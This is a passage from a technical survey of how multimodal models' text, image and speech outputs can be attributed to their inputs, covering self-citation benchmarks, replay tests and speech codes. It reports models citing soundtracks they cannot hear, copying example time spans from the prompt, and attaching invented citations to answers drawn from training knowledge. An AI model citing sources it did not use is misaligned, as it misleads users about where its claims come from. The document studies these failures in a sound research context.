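In 32 of 120 audio citations, the model repeated the example time span that the prompt included to show the format, clearly without using the audio. Such a citation looks like any other to the user and may be correct by accident.

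Asking for citations also changed the answers, and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3 to 55.3 percent. Even a perfect citation would then explain a different, often worse answer than the one the model would have given without being asked to cite. Asking for citations after the answer is complete avoids this, but the model then searches for a source to fit text it has already written.

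In the replay test for MiniCPM-o 4.5, however, hiding the quotes and video seconds that the model cited harmed its responses more than hiding the units that OmniTrace selected. A model's self-citations can therefore identify sources that affect its responses.

The result of this comparison depends as much on OmniTrace as on self-citation. Plain attention mass did poorly on MiniCPM's documents, so it was easy to beat, and trained head weights would be much harder to beat. Self-citation needs testing on each model and kind of input, because a result from Qwen2.5-Omni evidently doesn't carry over to MiniCPM.

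### MuRGAt: checking citations fact by fact

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MuRGAt, a benchmark for self-citation in answers that require reasoning. A model answers a question about a video with sound, writes out its reasoning, and cites a modality and a time for every claim about what can be seen or heard. The questions come from WorldSense, which mostly tests recognition of sights and sounds, and from Video-MMMU, which uses instructional videos with figures and graphs.

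The scoring has four steps:

1. Select the verifiable sentences, leaving out pure reasoning such as "therefore option B is wrong".
2. Calculate coverage, the share of these sentences with at least one citation.
3. Split each cited sentence into single facts, which inherit the sentence's citations.
4. Check the citations of each fact. Recall is the share of facts that their citations together fully support, and precision is the share of citations that the facts actually need.

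The overall score is coverage multiplied by the F1 of precision and recall.

Suppose a model writes, "The technician opened the inlet valve and the pump began to rattle," and cites the picture at seconds 12 to 15 and the sound at seconds 22 to 25. It adds, without a citation, that the needle trembled. One of two verifiable sentences has a citation, so coverage is 0.5. The cited sentence contains two facts, and the citations support both, so recall is 1. But both citations are attached to each fact, which needs only one, so precision is 0.5. The F1 is 0.67 and the overall score is 0.33.

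The loss of precision seems harsh, since both citations are right. Placing each citation right after its fact would avoid this loss. Wan and colleagues found that only 15 percent of sentences had several citations, and that when these were grouped at the end, human annotators accepted all of them for every fact. The rule therefore probably has little effect on the results.

#### The main results

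Wan and colleagues scored 100 questions automatically, using Gemini models as judges:

| Model | WorldSense, citation score | WorldSense, correct answers | Video-MMMU, citation score | Video-MMMU, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 | 66.2% | 56.9 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 | 70.0% | 41.8 | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 54.0% | 9.8 | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 61.0% | 4.8 | 51.0% |

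*Results when models cite while answering, from Wan and colleagues.*

On Video-MMMU, the two Gemini models were equally accurate, but Flash had a much higher citation score. The main reason seems to be that Pro left out more citations. Pro cited sources for 63.4 percent of its verifiable sentences and Flash for 88.2 percent. When Pro did cite, its F1 was slightly higher, at 67.3 compared with 64.5. This explanation is simpler than that of Wan and colleagues, who take the gap as a sign that stronger models often answer from knowledge and invent supporting citations.

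Asking for citations had mixed effects on accuracy. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct lost 3 points on WorldSense and 5 on Video-MMMU, while Qwen3-Omni-Thinking gained 4.5 points on WorldSense and lost 2 on Video-MMMU. With about 100 questions, such differences could easily be due to chance. These losses were all much smaller than the 17 points Qwen2.5-Omni lost.

In Wan and colleagues' tests, even the best models failed to ground roughly 30 to 35 percent of their claims. The paper doesn't report how often a correct answer comes with a wrong citation. For Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MMMU, 86 percent of the answers were correct, but multiplying coverage by recall suggests that only about 45 percent of the verifiable content had adequate citations. Unless the few wrong answers were far longer than the rest, many correct answers must include claims with no citation or an inadequate one.

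Human annotators, who checked 80 responses to 20 other questions, were stricter than the automatic judges. On Video-MMMU, they found that the citations fully supported only 24.8 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's facts, compared with 71.3 percent according to the judges. On WorldSense, the two figures were close, at 61.6 percent for the annotators and 66.6 percent for the judges. The human sample had only ten questions from each dataset, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the judges may also be too lenient about graphs and figures.

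The judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, probably mostly because of coverage, where the correlation was 0.97. Correlations were lower on the harder question of whether a citation supports a fact, at 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall.

#### Citing after the answer

Wan and colleagues also had models add or correct citations after answering. For Gemini 3 Pro on WorldSense, this raised the score from 51.7 to 65.2, mainly because more sentences got a citation. On Video-MMMU, its citation F1 fell from 67.3 to 43.7. In the examples the researchers inspected, models linked technical facts to introductory frames or irrelevant diagrams. A fact the model knew from training may have no source in the video, but asking for citations encourages the model to name one anyway.

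Structured programs did better. In the best version, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program that searched the video for evidence, described what it found and combined the descriptions into an answer. Its score on WorldSense rose from 64.4 to 76.4, but the share of correct answers fell from 66.2 to 60.0 percent. The model sometimes found the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

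#### Citing a soundtrack the model can't hear

Some models in the benchmark process only pictures but still cited the soundtrack. Audio made up 31.6 percent of Qwen3-VL-Thinking's citations on Video-MMMU. On WorldSense, the judges accepted 51.9 percent of that model's audio citations and 58.5 percent of Qwen3-VL-Instruct's, although neither model had access to the sound.

A model can guess from the picture when someone is speaking, and may read the words from captions. It could infer a rattle from the trembling needle in the pump video and cite the sound at second 22. A judge who plays that second would hear the rattle and accept the citation, even though silencing the soundtrack would not change the model's answer.

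## What changes when the model also generates images or speech?

The attributions described so far all explain generated text. Even for models that can speak, Yan and colleagues attributed only the written answers. To explain a generated image or speech, the experimenter can keep the same source units but needs a new target, which depends on how the model produces its output.

Some models predict every type of output from one vocabulary. Chameleon and Emu3 represent an image as discrete codes, which one decoder predicts in order, as it does words (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, *The Narrow Gate*, 2024). *AR-Omni* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to speech. Its vocabulary combines word pieces, image codes and speech codes, with special markers for where an image or a recording starts and ends. A network of 41 million parameters then turns the finished image codes into pixels.

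Other systems join a language model to a diffusion process, which turns random noise into an image over many steps. According to Cheng and colleagues, AnyGPT and MIO rely on a separate diffusion network of about 900 million parameters. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of more than 30 models, also describes hybrids that run the language model and the diffusion process inside one transformer.

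Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni each divide the work between two models. The Thinker processes the input and writes the text, and the Talker produces audio codes for the speech.

### Image codes

In a model with one vocabulary for text and images, every image code has a log-probability, so the replay test works on the saved codes without a new formula. But a single code means little by itself, and several codes may look almost the same when decoded.

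Suppose the model is drawing a patch of blue, and the codes for two nearly identical shades each have a probability of 0.4. The model picks one. Hiding a passage lowers the probability of the chosen code to 0.2 and raises the other to 0.6. The chosen code's log-probability falls by log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69 nats, although the picture would look the same. A better target is the total probability of all codes similar to the chosen one, which stays at 0.8.

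Cheng and colleagues point out a related problem in training, where the usual loss penalises every wrong image code equally. They add a second loss that measures distance in a fixed table of code embeddings. Such a table could also define the groups for attribution, although someone would have to check that codes with similar embeddings produce similar pixels.

Many image generators also use classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt. If guidance multiplies this difference by 5, an effect of 0.1 on a code's logit becomes 0.5. Replaying the output with guidance therefore inflates the prompt's effect, but leaving guidance out gives probabilities that the model didn't sample from.

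### When does an object get its colour?

Users are more likely to ask about a red car or three valves than about an individual code, such as code 217. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) is the closest thing to an attribution study at this level. It examines Janus-Pro, which generates an image as 576 codes, row by row on a 24 × 24 grid.

Huang used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". Huang copied the internal states for a chosen stretch of codes from one run into the other and recorded how often the car changed colour. Other pairs tested the number, position, size and material of objects. Copying the states for the first 48 codes changed the number of objects in half of the pairs. Reaching half took 84 codes for position and between 163 and 232 for colour, size and material.

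The first 48 codes fill only the top two rows of the grid. If a passage mentions three valves and the model draws them in the middle of the image, the earlier codes may already have determined how many there would be. A replay that keeps those codes fixed and scores only the codes showing the valves would then underestimate the passage's influence. Scoring the whole image would include the early codes, but also hundreds of background codes unrelated to the valves.

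The boundary between early and late attributes is less sharp than these numbers suggest. Copying states in the second quarter of the sequence changed the number or position of objects in 52 percent of pairs, compared with 62 percent for the first quarter. It changed colour or size in 58 percent of pairs, compared with 29 percent for the first quarter. Huang had only 10 to 12 usable pairs per attribute, and the confidence interval for the difference between these two patterns runs from 1 to 78 percentage points.

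Huang also tried to repair faulty images by adjusting 16 positions in the sequence. On colour prompts, adjusting either the beginning or the middle gave 47.5 percent accuracy, while adjusting a randomly placed stretch gave 62.5 percent. With 40 prompts per category, chance could explain much of this difference, but the results hardly support a precise map of where in the sequence colour is determined.

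The broad order has better support. It recurred in two other image generators, and *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) shows a similar pattern in example images, where noise in the first 58 codes changed the overall layout and noise in 58 codes from the middle changed only local details.

Huang's results also suggest caution with methods that look for information inside the model, because information can be present at a position without determining the output from there. A simple classifier could use the internal states to identify which of ten colours an object had, with 67 percent accuracy. But adding a colour's direction to the earliest states overrode a conflicting prompt in only 27 percent of trials, about as often as adding a random direction.

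### Diffusion images

A diffusion process has no next-token probability, because it revises the whole image at every step. The attribution target therefore has to be a property of the finished image. *Follow the Flow* (2025) takes this approach with text-to-image models. It encodes the prompt, keeps the vectors for some of the words and replaces the rest with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. The model then generates an image, and a vision-language model judges what the image shows.

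The same idea gives a simple score for a source:

effect = share of images with the property when the source is visible − share when it is hidden

If 18 of 20 diagrams show a bleed screw when the model has the manual passage and 6 of 20 do without it, the passage's effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. One image per condition isn't enough, because the result also depends on the starting noise. Using the same starting noise in both conditions reduces this variation. This measure also works for image codes, and it avoids the problem of early codes staying fixed during a replay.

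*Follow the Flow* replaces vectors only after the text encoder has mixed information between the words. So testing the effect of a word itself requires removing it before encoding, as with the placeholders for sound and images.

Another option, closer to the replay test, is to add noise to the finished image and measure how much worse the model predicts that noise when a source is hidden. This keeps the image fixed and needs no judge, but the result isn't in nats and can't be compared directly with a drop for text. No study seems to have tested either measure on a language model joined to a diffusion process.

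Attention is also harder to sum. Each diffusion step has its own attention weights, and Huang cites studies in which the early steps determine the composition while later ones can still change style and texture. Adding up the weights from all the steps would mix the sources of the composition with those of the style.

### Speech from two models

With spoken output, we can ask why the model chose its words and why it said them the way it did. How easily an experimenter can separate these two questions depends on what input the Talker receives.

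In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker receives the Thinker's text as plain tokens, along with features of the audio and visual input. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* says these features help with tasks such as preserving the speaker's voice and intonation in speech translation. If an experimenter silences the rattle but keeps the text when the model speaks sentence 2 of the pump answer, the Talker will still say "rattle", because the word is in its input. Any change in the speech codes reflects the Talker's direct use of the sound. To find out why the word is in the text, the experimenter has to replay the Thinker.

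The separation is less clean in Qwen2.5-Omni because, according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, its Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations. These can contain information about the rattle even at text positions. They can also change when the words stay the same, so the experimenter would have to save them from the intact run and reuse them.

The replay itself works on speech codes. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, used it to identify the encoder behind the Talker's training data. Each frame of 80 milliseconds has 16 codes. The Talker predicts the first, and a smaller module predicts the other 15. With cₜ,ₖ as code k of frame t, the score is

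ℓ = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ log P(cₜ,ₖ)

in nats per frame. When Chen rescored speech generated from the most probable codes, the first code of each frame still ranked first in 97 to 100 percent of frames.

A spoken word is a more useful target than a frame. If "rattle" lasts 0.4 seconds, it takes five frames and 80 codes. The first code in each frame contains most of the linguistic content, and the others add acoustic detail. It makes sense to score the first codes separately from the rest, because a change in tone could otherwise outweigh a change in the word. The experimenter also has to know which frames belong to the word. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes aligning text and speech units before interleaving them, which should make this easier.

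Saving the original codes is important because re-encoding the finished audio can give different ones. Chen encoded the same recordings with two graphics cards and two batch sizes. The first code in each frame matched 99.0 percent of the time, but the match across all 16 codes was only 76.0 percent. Changing the encoding software and numerical precision shifted the Talker's score by as much as 1.2 nats per frame, which could easily hide the effect of a source.

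No published study seems to attribute spoken output to the input in this way. The small open model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) would be convenient for a first test. Its Talker adds one input from the Thinker's internal states to another from the speech codes, so an experimenter could replace either one separately.

| Score | One vocabulary | Language model with diffusion | Separate speech model |
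|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | same sum as for text | separate weights at every diffusion step | needs a reading from each model |
| Drop in log-probability | works on saved codes | needs a new measure | works on saved codes, with one replay per model |
| Useful output unit | object or attribute | object or attribute | spoken word or tone of voice |

*How scores developed for text carry over to other output.*

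### An answer based on the model's own diagram

Suppose a model receives a passage from the pump manual. The passage explains that water flows through the inlet valve, past the bleed screw and into the pump. The model draws a diagram and then answers the question of which part comes just before the pump: "the bleed screw". Wen and colleagues write this process as

G = Gen(x), answer = Ans(x, G)

where x is the input and G is the generated image. The answer's immediate source may be the diagram, but the diagram's source is the passage.

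*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing these two levels in text, where credit to earlier generated tokens doesn't answer a question about the prompt. The test described earlier for a rewritten sentence can separate them here too. An experimenter alters the passage so that the bleed screw comes after the pump, has the model draw a new diagram, and scores the original answer with each combination:

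| Passage | Diagram | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | −0.2 |
| altered | original | −0.3 |
| original | redrawn | −0.9 |
| altered | redrawn | −2.2 |

*Invented values, in nats per token.*

Altering the passage causes a drop of only 0.1 if the original diagram stays, but 2.0 if the diagram changes too. Changing the diagram alone causes a smaller drop (0.7) because, as with the rewritten sentence, the original passage is still available. The experimenter should also redraw the diagram from the unaltered passage a few times, since two drawings of the same passage will differ.

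No one seems to have published this kind of test for generated images. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with and without an intermediate image and found that drawing first usually made the answers worse, though it helped with some spatial tasks, visual illusions and problems with several steps. An average change in accuracy suggests that the drawings affected some answers, but it doesn't show which ones.

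#### Decoding and encoding again

If the diagram's codes stay in the sequence, the answer can attend to them directly, and a method that counts indirect paths can trace the answer back through them to the passage. But some systems turn the diagram into pixels and feed it back through an image encoder. The answer then attends to new vectors that have no attention link to the original codes. A path-counting method would find no route from the passage through the diagram to the answer, even though the passage determined what the diagram shows.

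*OmniGen-AR* (2026) uses one tokenizer for input and output images. This makes their codes more alike, but a generated image may still get different codes when it is encoded again. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) and *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) both treat this mismatch as a central obstacle because it can make a watermark in the original codes hard to find. Text tokens can also change when text is encoded again, for example when a tokenizer merges two generated tokens into one.

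The attribution therefore needs two parts, connected through the diagram's pixels. The first traces the answer to regions of the diagram, and the second uses the saved codes to trace those regions to the passage. Each code has a known place on the grid, so we can match the regions by location even when the codes differ.

#### The marker after the image

Keeping the image codes in the sequence also complicates attribution. Serra and colleagues found that in Chameleon, information about an image reaches the text mainly through the marker that ends the image. Blocking the text's attention to this marker lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's caption score from 0.48 to 0.04, while blocking attention to the image codes lowered it only to 0.27. Copying the marker's internal state from a picture of another animal changed the model's preferred answer to that animal in about 90 percent of cases.

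OmniTrace excludes formatting tokens from its sources, which makes sense for the attention sinks described earlier. In Chameleon, however, the same rule would exclude the main path by which information from the diagram reaches the answer. Attention mass on the image codes could also be misleading, because in the middle and final layers the last image code received 66 to 86 percent of the text's attention to the image, but its internal state contained almost no information about what the image showed.

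These experiments used input images, so generated diagrams might behave differently. The pattern also varies between models. For questions about images, blocking the marker harmed Emu3 less than blocking the image codes did, and Janus sends visual information through many tokens. Fine-tuning can also change the route within a single model. After Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the marker hidden, it performed almost as well without the marker as with it.
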